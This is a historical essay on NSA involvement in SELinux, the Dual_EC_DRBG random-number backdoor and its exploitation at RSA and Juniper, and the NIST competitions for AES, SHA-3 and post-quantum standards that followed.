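People worried about a back door from the start. At the Maryland meeting that Jackson describes, someone in the back row asked whether SELinux contained one. Loscocco replied that nobody could put a back door in open-source software without someone discovering it. Larry Loeb, who had examined the code for an IBM website, was more careful. He had seen nothing suspicious, but he said a real answer would require searching for non-obvious dependencies, and added, "I can't truly prove it mathematically."

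One reader of Slashdot's *PGP Division to Work With NSA on Secure Linux* predicted that the NSA's system would protect its users "against everybody except the NSA". Alan Cox, a leading kernel developer at Red Hat, agreed that the agency's name was a problem. He wrote in *rawhide report* (Cox, 2004) that nobody would trust the code if many others, including the NSA's foreign counterparts, had not been reviewing it. He thought the agency was much more likely to have tampered with processors than with SELinux. Cox gave no evidence that foreign agencies had reviewed the code, though they had reason to.

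On a mailing list for users of Fedora, Red Hat's community distribution, Magnusson (2005) asked in *NSA motives* why an agency famous for spying would make everyone's computers harder to break into. He reasoned that any back door must be very well hidden, since an obvious one would quickly be found. Smalley had already told the list that SELinux was open source, part of the main kernel and a community project with significant outside contributions. Another participant in *NSA motives* (2005) did not trust the government but worried more about the Patriot Act than about back doors.

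In April 2008, readers of the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog debated whether to trust SELinux, and most of those who gave a clear answer said yes (Schneier on Security (2008)). Several argued that the NSA would be foolish to risk its reputation on a trick it could use only once. One reader asked whether anyone really sat down with the source, and another joked that he was on the fifth line. Russell Coker, who had worked on SELinux for almost seven years, said the NSA code he had reviewed was better than typical Linux code. His is one of the few comments from somebody who had clearly read a lot of it.

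In September 2013, the Guardian published documents about the NSA's efforts to defeat encryption. The same day, Perez (2013), in *Turning off SELINUX*, told other Fedora users that he was switching SELinux off until he heard of a thorough review by a team from outside the United States. He accepted that SELinux had nothing to do with encryption and still thought it was a good idea, but after the news he trusted its author, the NSA, less.

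Some of the alarm came from a misunderstanding. Richter (2013), in *Why IBM Throws Another Billion At Linux (With NSA-Designed Backdoor)*, described SELinux's "access control" as a back door, when the term means restrictions on what programs and users may do. A user on an SELinux mailing list raised a more reasonable question in January 2014, asking why anyone should trust SELinux and adding that he lacked the time and energy to audit its policies. Wolff (2014), in *A question of trust*, answered that other kernel developers had looked at its code and that it was probably not much riskier than the rest of the kernel. Doug (2014) warned that turning SELinux off would leave any hypothetical back door in place while removing protection against other attackers.

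A later commenter on Schneier's blog suggested a motive for the NSA that would not require a back door. SELinux stops accidental leaks and common malware, but the agency's own hackers can attack parts of the system that SELinux does not protect. On this view, the NSA could improve everyone's defences without giving up much of its ability to spy. This is speculation, but it answers Magnusson's question.

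### Red Hat, Android and the change of name

Red Hat did much of the work that made SELinux usable. Its engineers helped prepare the code for the kernel and wrote a "targeted" policy that confined selected services without restricting most of what ordinary users did. The company had a commercial motive. Coker says that a security evaluation of its system with SELinux was meant to allow sales to the US government.

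SELinux came to Android around the time of the 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance. That July, Android Authority's *Yes, the NSA contributed code to Android* (2013) told readers not to panic, because the code was public. SELinux was already in Android 4.3 and the Samsung Galaxy S4, but by default it only recorded violations of its rules and did not block them. *Protecting the Android TCB with SELinux* (2014), by Smalley, who by then worked at the NSA, reports that Google began enforcing the rules in Android 4.4 and Samsung did so in updates to its phones. Google went ahead despite the leaks, but this is weak evidence that Android users trusted the agency, because most of them never made a choice about SELinux.

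In 2023 Smalley, in *selinux*, changed "NSA SELinux" to "SELinux" in the kernel's comments and help text. He explained that a wide community had long since taken over development, but said the agency "continues to help maintain" the software. Moore (2023), in *[GIT PULL] SELinux patches for v6.6*, sent the change to Torvalds and called SELinux "a true community project". Christian Göttsche wrote 24 of the 33 patches in that batch. Smalley wrote two, which removed the name and updated his email address.

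Phoronix's *SELinux In Linux 6.6 Removes References To Its Origins* puts the change in the context of a decade of bad publicity for the NSA. Whatever the motive, the patch changed a label and did not affect the code's security. The list of contributors is a better guide than the label to how far SELinux still depends on the NSA.

### What made the code acceptable

Readable source was probably necessary for people to accept SELinux from a spy agency, but it was not enough on its own, contrary to the usual lesson. In *have ya'll seen this?* (2014), a discussion among members of a Linux users' group, one contributor argued that if the NSA had supplied SELinux without source, the Snowden revelations would have led to a huge call for its removal. But Linux later removed Speck, an NSA cipher that anybody could read, and Perez turned SELinux off despite being able to read it.

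The limit on what most hooks could do made a bad policy less dangerous. It probably did little to settle whether the code contained a back door, since malicious kernel code could ignore the limit, and the suspicious users quoted here seldom mentioned the limit.

Replaceability is a stronger explanation, because Torvalds asked for it. When a reader of Slashdot's *New Security-Enhanced Linux Release* worried in 2001 about what else the NSA might plan to add, another replied that users could plug in whatever security design they liked. In 2008, one of Schneier's readers complained that SELinux developers were pressing to abolish LSM and make theirs the only module, which would have removed this protection. Users still had a choice in 2016, when *Writing your own security module* (Corbet, 2016) reported a good selection of modules.

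Even so, SELinux was harder to replace on an installed system than in principle. Heskett (2007), in *How NSA access was built into Windows*, records that many Fedora programs depended on an SELinux library, and that a user who forcibly removed it could no longer start his computer. The user could have turned off the checks instead, but the code would have stayed on his machine.

Maintainers from outside the NSA gave users someone else to trust and could fix mistakes in the code. This probably mattered most after 2013. Red Hat had engineers who knew the code and could judge it themselves, but a user like Perez had to rely on somebody else's review. However, SELinux has had readable source, replaceable modules and outside developers for as long as it has been in the kernel, so we cannot tell from its history how much each contributed.

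SELinux has no known back door after more than 20 years, which is reassuring, but how much depends on how well people have searched. Suppose someone starts with a 5% suspicion that it has one. If reviewers find nothing, that suspicion should fall to about 1% if they would catch 80% of such back doors, but only to about 4% if they would catch 20%. Nobody knows the true figure, and reviewers have a lot to check. One version of Fedora's policy contained about 96,000 rules granting access, compared with about 1,250 in an early version for Android. Reviewing the kernel code would not reveal a dangerous rule in the policy.

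Users may have disabled SELinux because it was difficult to use, rather than because it came from the NSA. Theodore Ts'o, a prominent kernel developer, gave it up after it stopped his applications from working, concluding that "life is too short for SELinux". In *have ya'll seen this?*, John Broome joked that the NSA might have made SELinux difficult on purpose so that everyone would turn it off. Some people, including marcH (2013) in *Android 4.3*, objected both that it was almost impossible to configure or audit and that the NSA had designed it. No survey separates the two motives. Android's designers removed much of the difficulty by fixing a small policy in advance, which required no work from phone owners or app developers.

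## Dual_EC_DRBG: how a back door entered a public standard

SELinux reached Linux as source code that outsiders could read, rewrite and switch off. In the same years, the NSA also contributed a method to a public standard for generating random numbers, but the method relied on a constant whose origin outsiders could not check. NIST published it in 2006 as Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator). In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a back door into the method, and NIST began to withdraw it.

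### What a random number generator does for encryption

Encryption protects a message only if nobody can guess the key, so keys have to be random. When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, both computers generate new random numbers. The computers keep some secret and use them to make the keys. They send others, called nonces, unencrypted, because nonces only have to be different each time. The same generator often produces both kinds, so an eavesdropper who sees the nonces must not be able to work out the secret numbers.

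A computer can gather only a little true randomness from unpredictable events in its hardware. As *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) explains, a generator like Dual_EC_DRBG stretches this short "seed" into a long series of random-looking bits. It keeps a secret number, called its state, which it updates as it produces output. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the output that follows, including future keys, unless the generator takes in fresh randomness. They can then use those keys to read encrypted traffic without breaking the encryption method.

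### The construction in symbols

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point P by a whole number s means adding s copies of P together, which gives another point on the curve, sP. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP on curves of the size the standard uses. Finding s is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

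The standard fixes two points, P and Q. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out the algorithm as follows, where s is the secret state and x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point:

- output: r = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits
- next state: s′ = x(sP)

On the smallest of the standard's three curves, s and r are 256 bits long, so each step gives the user 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

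An eavesdropper who sees r cannot work back to s. However, on these curves there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Suppose that somebody knows d and, for the moment, sees all of r. The equation of the curve gives the other coordinate, apart from a plus or minus sign that makes no difference here, so this person can reconstruct the point R = sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

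and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the next state.

The same trick works with ordinary numbers. Let Q = 5 and d = 7, so that P = 35, and let the secret s be 4. The eavesdropper sees sQ = 20 and multiplies it by 7 to get 140, which is 4 × 35, or sP. With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide 20 by 5 to find s. On the curve, nobody has a practical way to divide, so only someone who knows d can get from sQ to sP.

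An attacker can easily try every value of the 16 missing bits. There are 65,536, and only about half give a point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,000 candidates. The attacker calculates the next state from each candidate and checks which one correctly predicts the output that follows. Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, tested this with a Q they had made themselves, so they knew its relation to P. In every experiment they describe in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They suggested dropping about half the bits instead, which would leave an attacker with about 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far too many for any computer to try.

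### An unexplained parameter

Only someone who knows d can use the back door. A designer who produces Q by multiplying P by a secret number can easily work out d. Alternatively, she can run a published phrase through a hash function (a standard one-way calculation) and use the result as the coordinate of Q. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and nobody learns d, including the designer. Both methods give a point that looks like any other, so nobody can tell from Q alone whether anyone knows d.

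P was the usual starting point of the curve. The standard gave Q as a long number with no explanation of where it came from. An engineer could check that Q was on the curve and that a program had copied it correctly, but could not learn d, because that would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem. Even an honest designer who had used the first method and then destroyed the secret number could not have proved it, so users could only guess at the designer's honesty.

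Explaining only part of the derivation still leaves room for doubt. The NSA also generated elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures by hashing seeds. Anyone can repeat the hashing, but the agency did not explain how it chose the seeds. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have found a weak curve by trying about a million seeds. His is one of the expert reports attached to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the same panel, wrote that most experts believe these curves have no back door.

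An unexplained choice can also be an improvement. In the 1970s NIST's predecessor consulted the NSA on the Data Encryption Standard, and the published version contained unexplained changes to some internal tables. Outside cryptographers later found that the changes protected the cipher against an attack they had not known about. The NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which weakened the cipher. NIST's staff therefore had some reason both to value the agency's advice and to be wary of it.

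### How the design got through the committees

The work began in 1998 in X9, a standards committee for the American financial industry. It made little progress until about 2003, when John Kelsey of NIST joined. Kelsey recalled in his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that the work became mainly a US government effort by NIST and the NSA, with some participation from Canada's CSE, the agency behind Assemblyline. X9 did not give the public free access to its documents, so few academics saw the drafts.

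The NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG. Its supporters argued that its security rested on one well-studied mathematical problem, and a presenter at a NIST workshop in July 2004 said that it was slow but offered "increased assurance". The United States also promoted the design abroad. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved a draft standard on random numbers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. The American delegation objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that contained the algorithm and the same elliptic curve points. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG.

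In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had given the workshop presentation, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied within half an hour that Q was essentially a public key derived from "some random private key". That private key is the secret that opens the back door. Johnson wrote that a more standard method would also have worked, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why Johnson's answer was significant.

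In January 2005 the Canadian company Certicom filed a provisional patent application in which Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone described how to exploit the back door and how to choose points that prevented it. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department for a secrecy review that spring. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the back door by April 2005. Brown later said that he had tried to make the possibility of a back door public "at first quietly", through the patent and a paper in March 2006. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST had issued its standard.

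Niels Ferguson, one of the Microsoft researchers, raised the same problem with the X9 committee in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for federal certification. According to Kelsey, the back door "didn't seem like a real threat" to the group. The compromise was an appendix to the standard on how users could generate their own points.

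The compromise had little effect. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a page on a website that Bernstein and his co-authors run, quotes the standard's advice to keep the supplied points "to avoid using potentially weak points". Products that sought certification had to use them. As far as NIST knows, nobody ever generated new ones. Preneel thought the argument about existing devices was very weak, because two computers can communicate without using the same random number generator. NIST could have kept certifying the old devices while recommending a new Q to everyone else.

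A second problem came up in March 2006, when Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, sent NIST a paper showing that the output was biased, with some patterns appearing more often than they would by chance. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko at Eindhoven improved on his result and called the generator insecure. Gjøsteen described the practical impact as modest, but a random number generator is supposed to have no detectable bias. Dropping many more bits from each output would have reduced the bias and closed the back door. Felten writes that the NSA told NIST the change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

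NIST published the algorithm in June 2006, with its bias intact, in Special Publication 800-90. Some accounts, including *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022), wrongly call this document a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS). The publication offered a choice of four generators, and nobody had to pick Dual_EC_DRBG. Its connection with FIPS was indirect. Companies needed certification under FIPS 140-2 to sell encryption products to federal agencies, which gave them good reason to build in generators that NIST had approved.

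### The warning in 2007

Shumow and Ferguson made the problem widely known in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. On one slide, they stressed that they were not saying NIST had intentionally put in a back door. They did not know how the designer had chosen Q, so they could not tell whether the designer knew the secret number.

That November Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use the algorithm under any circumstances. NIST wrote back that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and that it would not withdraw the algorithm. Preneel later called this reply evasive and argued that NIST should have found out who had generated the points and told the public. Kelsey's exchange with Johnson three years earlier already contained much of the answer.

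Most public cryptographers then lost interest in the algorithm. They assumed no one would use it, because it was biased, at least a hundred times slower than the alternatives, and now looked suspicious. But NIST was still certifying products that contained it. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) counted 401 certified implementations of the standard's generators, of which 66 included Dual_EC_DRBG and six offered no other generator.

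### The disclosures of 2013 and the RSA contract

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published reports based on documents from Edward Snowden. They described the NSA's SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project, which had a budget of about $250 million a year and whose aims included inserting weaknesses into commercial encryption and influencing standards. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in a standard that NIST adopted in 2006. The *Times* did not name the algorithm at first, but the description clearly fitted Dual_EC_DRBG.

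The leaked memos may have exaggerated the NSA's role. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* repeats their claim that the agency "became the sole editor" of the publication. But according to Kelsey's 2015 slides, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, NIST staff contributed two of the publication's four generators and extensively modified a third.

Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the publication for comment. It removed the algorithm from a new draft on 21 April 2014 and issued the final revision without it in June 2015.

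RSA Security, a leading American encryption company, had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in BSAFE, a library of encryption code that other companies built into their products. BSAFE customers who kept the default settings were therefore already using the algorithm by that September, when Ari Juels, RSA's chief scientist, spoke to reporters. Scientific American's *NSA Efforts to Evade Encryption Technology Damaged U.S. Cryptography Standard* reports his view that companies were unlikely to enable it, though he may not have had BSAFE's default in mind.

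In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE, according to Threatpost and others. RSA categorically denied entering a secret contract to include a generator it knew was flawed. It said it chose the algorithm in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and relied on NIST's guidance when doubts arose in 2007. RSA did not say in that statement whether the NSA had paid for the choice. The report and the denial could both be accurate, since RSA may have taken the money without knowing why the NSA wanted the generator to be the default.

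RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, gave another reason in 2014. He said that most of the demand for RSA's encryption tools by then came from the federal government and its suppliers, and that the default helped RSA meet certification requirements. That explains why BSAFE included an approved generator, but not why RSA made the slowest of the four the default.

### Testing the back door in real software

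The attack described in the 2007 talk required the attacker to see a long enough run of output. Real programs reveal only some of their random numbers, so it was unclear how useful the back door would be. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tested it on TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014).

Nobody outside the NSA was known to have the secret number d for the official points, so the researchers replaced P and Q in four software libraries with their own points, for which they knew d. They then measured how long a 16-processor cluster took to recover a connection's keys.

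| Library | Was Dual_EC_DRBG the default? | Longest time to recover the keys |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | 1 to 3 hours, depending on the traffic seen |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | No | 1 second to 83 minutes or more, depending on what the attacker knew |

The times vary because each library revealed a different amount of output and some added other data to the state. The C version of BSAFE exposed an unusually long run of bytes. Checkoway and colleagues thought mass surveillance of all connections through that library was probably possible, but that with the others it would depend on the attacker's computing power and the amount of traffic.

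A bug stopped OpenSSL from running when a user selected Dual_EC_DRBG, yet a testing laboratory had certified the code. Probably nobody had ever used the option, and the certification had not established that it worked or was safe.

The researchers also contacted every IPv4 address and collected replies from 21.8 million web servers. They could recognise the Java version of BSAFE from its replies but could not reliably detect the C version, so their count of servers running RSA's code was only a minimum. They also could not tell whether a Microsoft server had the algorithm switched on. The study shows how much damage a person who knew d could do, but not that anybody did it.

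### The altered Juniper firewalls

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Businesses and government agencies used these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between separate sites. One of the unauthorised changes replaced Q, which allowed an outsider to decrypt the VPN traffic.

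ScreenOS used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own Q instead of the standard's. Juniper had said in 2013 that ScreenOS also passed the output through a second, unrelated generator, which should have made the back door useless because an eavesdropper would never see the first generator's output. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues examined this claim in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). They reverse-engineered successive versions of the software to see how it produced random numbers and keys, then installed their own Q on a real firewall and tried to decrypt its traffic.

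They succeeded by recording a single VPN connection. Because of a programming error, the second generator never ran. The same 2008 release introduced Dual_EC_DRBG, this error, and several other changes that made the back door easier to use. The intruder, who seems to have altered the code in 2012, therefore had to change very little. A reviewer who compared the two versions of Q would have seen one random-looking number in place of another.

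Juniper never showed how it produced its original Q, so whoever generated that point may have been able to read the traffic from 2008 onwards. In its first repair, the company restored the old Q, and it did not promise to remove the algorithm until January 2016.

Felten argued in 2014 that a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG would also make users less secure against criminals and foreign intelligence services. He was rejecting a defence some people make of back doors, that only the agency holding the secret can use them. At Juniper, an intruder didn't need to steal the NSA's secret. Because the algorithm was already in place, the intruder could create its own back door by replacing one constant.

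### Was it deliberate?

The evidence that the NSA intended the back door is circumstantial but strong. Nobody has published d, and the NSA has never said that it kept the number. But the agency designed the algorithm, supplied the points, blocked discussion of a safer way to generate Q and resisted a correction that would have closed the back door. Its documents describe a programme to weaken standards. If Reuters was right, it also paid to have a slow and biased generator made the default in a widely used product.

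Two other changes would have helped someone who knew d. In March 2007 NIST revised the algorithm to update its state once more after each request, officially to protect earlier output if somebody stole the state. Project Bullrun points out that the revision also made the back door work in cases where the 2006 version had accidentally blocked it. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal called Extended Random, under which TLS connections would reveal longer random numbers. The researchers found it, switched off, in the Java version of BSAFE and calculated that it could make an attack up to 65,000 times faster. Bernstein and colleagues could find no sound security reason for it. Both changes fit the pattern, but neither proves much alone, since the first had a plausible purpose and no standards body adopted the second.

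Richard George, a technical director on the NSA's defensive side until 2011, gave an innocent explanation in a May 2014 talk. He said the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. He also said the NSA had been happy for others to use different points. His account fits the Defense Department's existing devices, but it is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA, and it omits the rule that certified products had to include the original points. George added that no critic had generated their own parameters and shown that the attack worked in practice. But Shumow and Ferguson had done much of this in 2007, and Checkoway and colleagues had posted their attacks on real software a month before he spoke.

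In the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2015, Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, called the agency's failure to drop its support for the algorithm after the 2007 warning "regrettable". He apologised for the delay but did not admit to a back door. In 2020 Reuters reported that the NSA had told the staff of Senator Ron Wyden about a "lessons learned" report on the affair, then said it could not find the document.

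The experts who reviewed the case for NIST in 2014 did not all agree. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, thought the standard "almost certainly" contained a back door for the NSA, and Felten considered it highly likely. Steve Lipner of Microsoft found many failures of process but saw no clear signs in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm. The panel had little time, did not see all the internal documents, and relied mainly on NIST's staff to learn what had happened. Even so, a deliberate back door explains more of the evidence than any innocent account.

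The evidence against NIST is much weaker. Felten believed its staff had acted in good faith. Preneel called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it was complicit. If NIST's staff had been part of the plan, Kelsey would have had little reason to ask where Q came from.

### Why public criticism did not remove it

Public review found both flaws before NIST published the standard, but the reviewers had no way to remove them. They could not calculate d or prove that nobody knew it, and only the standards bodies could replace Q. Torvalds could make the NSA's developers rework SELinux before he accepted it into Linux, but the equivalent decision about Dual_EC_DRBG belonged to a small committee in which the NSA was one of the main authors.

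NIST was poorly placed to overrule the NSA. Felten found that it had no expert on elliptic curves at the time, and its staff concentrated on the generators they understood. In one internal draft, Kelsey marked a passage about the mathematics as "the limit of my competence" and asked somebody, perhaps "one of the NSA guys", to check it. Kelsey later listed other causes: the editing group played down outside criticism, someone on the committee championed Dual_EC_DRBG, and record-keeping was poor. People raised the same concerns several times, but nobody had to resolve them.

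One of NIST's own staff told the 2014 panel that NIST had also asked itself the wrong question. It had asked whether it thought there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Judging whether there was a back door meant judging the NSA's honesty, and the algorithm stayed because nobody could prove bad faith. The committee knew in 2005 that a back door was mathematically possible.

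NIST could have acted on that answer with little effort. Felten suggested that it could have held a public ceremony to generate new points, or added a final scrambling step so that the output no longer revealed useful information about the generator's state. NIST could also have dropped the algorithm, since it had three others. Any of these steps would have protected users without anyone accusing the NSA of lying.

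Users could also choose another generator or make their own points, but the certification rule discouraged new points, and many people who relied on BSAFE didn't know which generator it used. The experts who could have told them had mostly stopped following the issue, and didn't go back to NIST's list of certified products until the Snowden documents prompted them to.

Felten added that NIST would have been wrong to keep the NSA's points even if it had somehow known the agency was honest. Others could not have known this, and a standard is of little use if people avoid it because they suspect a back door.

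## How NIST's public competitions work and whether they restored trust

People had distrusted a NIST standard before Dual_EC_DRBG. In April 1993 the public learned of the Clipper chip, which the US government had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The NSA had written the chip's encryption algorithm and kept it secret. The government also planned to hold a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators could decrypt calls. Kostyuk and Landau report that when NIST asked for comments on making the design a federal standard, it received 318 against and 2 in favour.

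NIST approved the standard anyway in February 1994, in a document that specified neither the algorithm nor how the keys were split. The same year, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could encrypt with Clipper and leave the government without a usable key. Few people bought the device, and the plan failed.

The comments had little effect partly because NIST was not free to act on them. Under a 1989 agreement, NIST and the NSA each appointed three members to a joint working group. Disputes could go up to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, and Defense was likely to win. NIST's members objected to Clipper, but the NSA's members overrode them. Few outsiders knew this, so NIST looked as if it had ignored the public.

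### The AES competition

By 1997 NIST needed to replace its Data Encryption Standard, whose 56-bit key had become too short. Volunteers with thousands of linked computers found one such key in 96 days, and in 1998 a machine built for $250,000 found another in 56 hours. NIST decided to choose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in public.

NIST began by publishing draft criteria, then took comments and held a workshop before finalizing them. It would judge entries on security, cost and practical qualities such as simplicity and how well they ran in both hardware and software. Few academics came to the workshop, so NIST held later meetings alongside academic conferences.

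In September 1997, NIST invited anyone to submit a design for a new encryption standard. It received 15 complete entries, only one of them from an entirely American team. The entrants presented their designs in California in August 1998 and then tried to break one another's. Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, was broken almost as soon as the company presented it. Six cryptographers published the attack, including Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier, who later warned against Dual_EC_DRBG.

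After a second conference, in Rome, NIST cut the field to five and published its reasons. Researchers spent another round attacking the finalists and found no serious flaw in any. NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and made it the federal Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. Two years later the NSA approved AES for classified information in products it had certified.

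The NSA's role worried people throughout. Kostyuk and Landau describe two awkward possibilities, neither of which happened. The NSA might have entered its own design, or it might have privately told NIST that another entrant's design had a classified weakness, which NIST could not then have explained to the public.

### What a competition leaves open

This kind of competition removes the easiest way to tamper, because the agency no longer writes the algorithm. It could not supply a constant like the point Q in Dual_EC_DRBG and decline to discuss it. A spy agency could still recruit an outside designer, but rivals would have good reason to question an unexplained number, and the entry would probably lose.

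The organiser still sets the criteria and picks the winner. If the NSA had secretly known how to break one of the five finalists, it could have pressed NIST to choose that one, and the public attacks would not have revealed the weakness. The NSA would have had to find an attack that the best outside experts missed, which is much harder than planting a flaw. In the 1970s, though, it did know of an attack that academics had not yet discovered.

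The organiser can also alter the winning design afterwards. NIST ran a second competition to choose a hash function, to be called SHA-3. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. In 2012 NIST chose Keccak, designed by a team that again included Daemen. Keccak works on a block of 1,600 bits and keeps some of them, called the capacity, out of direct contact with the message. A larger capacity makes the function slower but harder to attack. In August 2013 NIST's John Kelsey presented a plan to reduce the capacity. For the 256-bit version, this would cut the number of attempts needed to find a message matching a given fingerprint from 2²⁵⁶ to about 2¹²⁸.

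Nobody can carry out 2¹²⁸ attempts, and the change would have made SHA-3 faster. Keccak's designers defended it as consistent with their own work. But the first Snowden reports on encryption appeared a few weeks after NIST proposed it, and critics objected that NIST was weakening a design after the public had finished testing it. NIST dropped the change that November and published the standard in 2015 with the original capacities.

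The competition let anyone see the change by comparing the plan with the winning entry, but it could not make people believe NIST's reason for it. Users probably ended up with a slower function than they needed, so distrust can do harm even when nobody has tampered with anything.

### The 2014 review and the 2016 rules

The outside experts who examined Dual_EC_DRBG for NIST in 2014 also recommended that NIST involve more outside cryptographers and hire more of its own, so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Ronald Rivest went further and asked that all communication between the two agencies about standards be in writing and on the public record.

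NIST published new rules in 2016 as NISTIR 7977. Under them, NIST would accept contributions to proposed standards only in writing, which leaves a record of who suggested what. If the NSA or another agency helped to develop a standard, NIST would name that agency, although the law may prevent it from naming the individuals. Previously a reader could easily miss the NSA's part. For example, Kelsey says the publication containing Dual_EC_DRBG mentioned its NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements. He also says NIST would answer every public comment in public and require open analysis of any algorithm from the NSA.

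NIST's cryptography staff also grew, from four when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG to more than twelve by 2019, plus five or six visiting researchers a year, some of them paid by foreign governments. This may matter more than the formal rules, because a rule that lets NIST reject the NSA's advice is of little use if nobody at NIST can tell when the advice is bad, as was the case with elliptic curves in 2005.

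Kelsey doubted that procedures would prevent a repeat. He told a cryptography conference in 2015 that the changes might help, "but mostly they're not enough". He put more faith in expertise, a different culture at NIST and the recognition that serious attackers target standards. He also admitted that NIST had not worked out how to record useful comments that people made in conversation or under a confidentiality agreement.

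### The post-quantum process

NIST soon had to find out whether cryptographers would still work with it, because RSA and elliptic-curve encryption needed replacements. A large quantum computer could break both, and an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. Experts from around the world came to a 2015 workshop on replacements, and NIST's call for designs then drew 82 submissions from 25 countries.

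NIST avoided the word "competition" because its rules required a competition to have one winner, and it wanted several algorithms of different kinds. Otherwise the process resembled the one for AES, with published attacks, conferences and a report after each round. Some of these attacks broke candidates that had reached the late rounds. In early 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST had just moved into a fourth round, in about an hour on a single processor core.

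These failures are good evidence that the process finds bad designs, but they are also slightly alarming because both designs had survived several years of public study.

NIST (2024) published the first three standards on 13 August 2024. ML-KEM, based on a design called Kyber, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and the other two are for digital signatures. A fourth standard was in development in June 2026, according to NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017, updated 2026). In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, a second method for agreeing on keys. Its *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* points to a report that explains why it rejected the two rival designs. A separate search for more signature methods reached its third round in May 2026 with nine candidates.

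NIST is phasing out the older algorithms. It set out its plans in October 2026 in Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every approved key size.

### Bernstein's objections

Kostyuk and Landau call Daniel Bernstein "largely an outlier" in his distrust of NIST, but he is a formidable one. He beat the US government in court in the 1990s over its limits on publishing encryption code, helped analyse Dual_EC_DRBG and designed some of the most widely used alternatives to NIST's algorithms.

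One of Daniel J. Bernstein's complaints is that NIST has not disclosed enough about the NSA's part in the post-quantum process. In August 2022 he announced a lawsuit for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The blog index in his *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026) lists it as his second suit against the government. Whatever the records contain, it is fair to criticize NIST because he had to sue for them, since the agency had put transparency first among its principles.

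He also argued in 2023 that NIST had overstated the security of Kyber-512, the smallest version of Kyber, by multiplying the effort of computation by the effort of using memory when it should have added them. Similarly, a shopper who spends $5 on bread and $5 on milk has spent $10, not $25. NIST denied making such an error. Outsiders could have this argument because the design and the estimates were public, which makes it healthier than the argument over Q, where outsiders had no way to do the calculations.

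NIST had also changed Kyber before publishing it, as it had tried to do with Keccak. *ML-KEM Mythbusting* (2025), by the cryptographer Schmieg, defends one of these changes, the removal of a final scrambling step. Schmieg writes that applications normally add a similar step themselves, and that one of Kyber's authors had encouraged NIST to make the change.

### The dispute over using ML-KEM alone

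Since 2025 Bernstein has focused on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes the TLS protocol. He objects to a proposal to let TLS use ML-KEM without an older algorithm alongside it.

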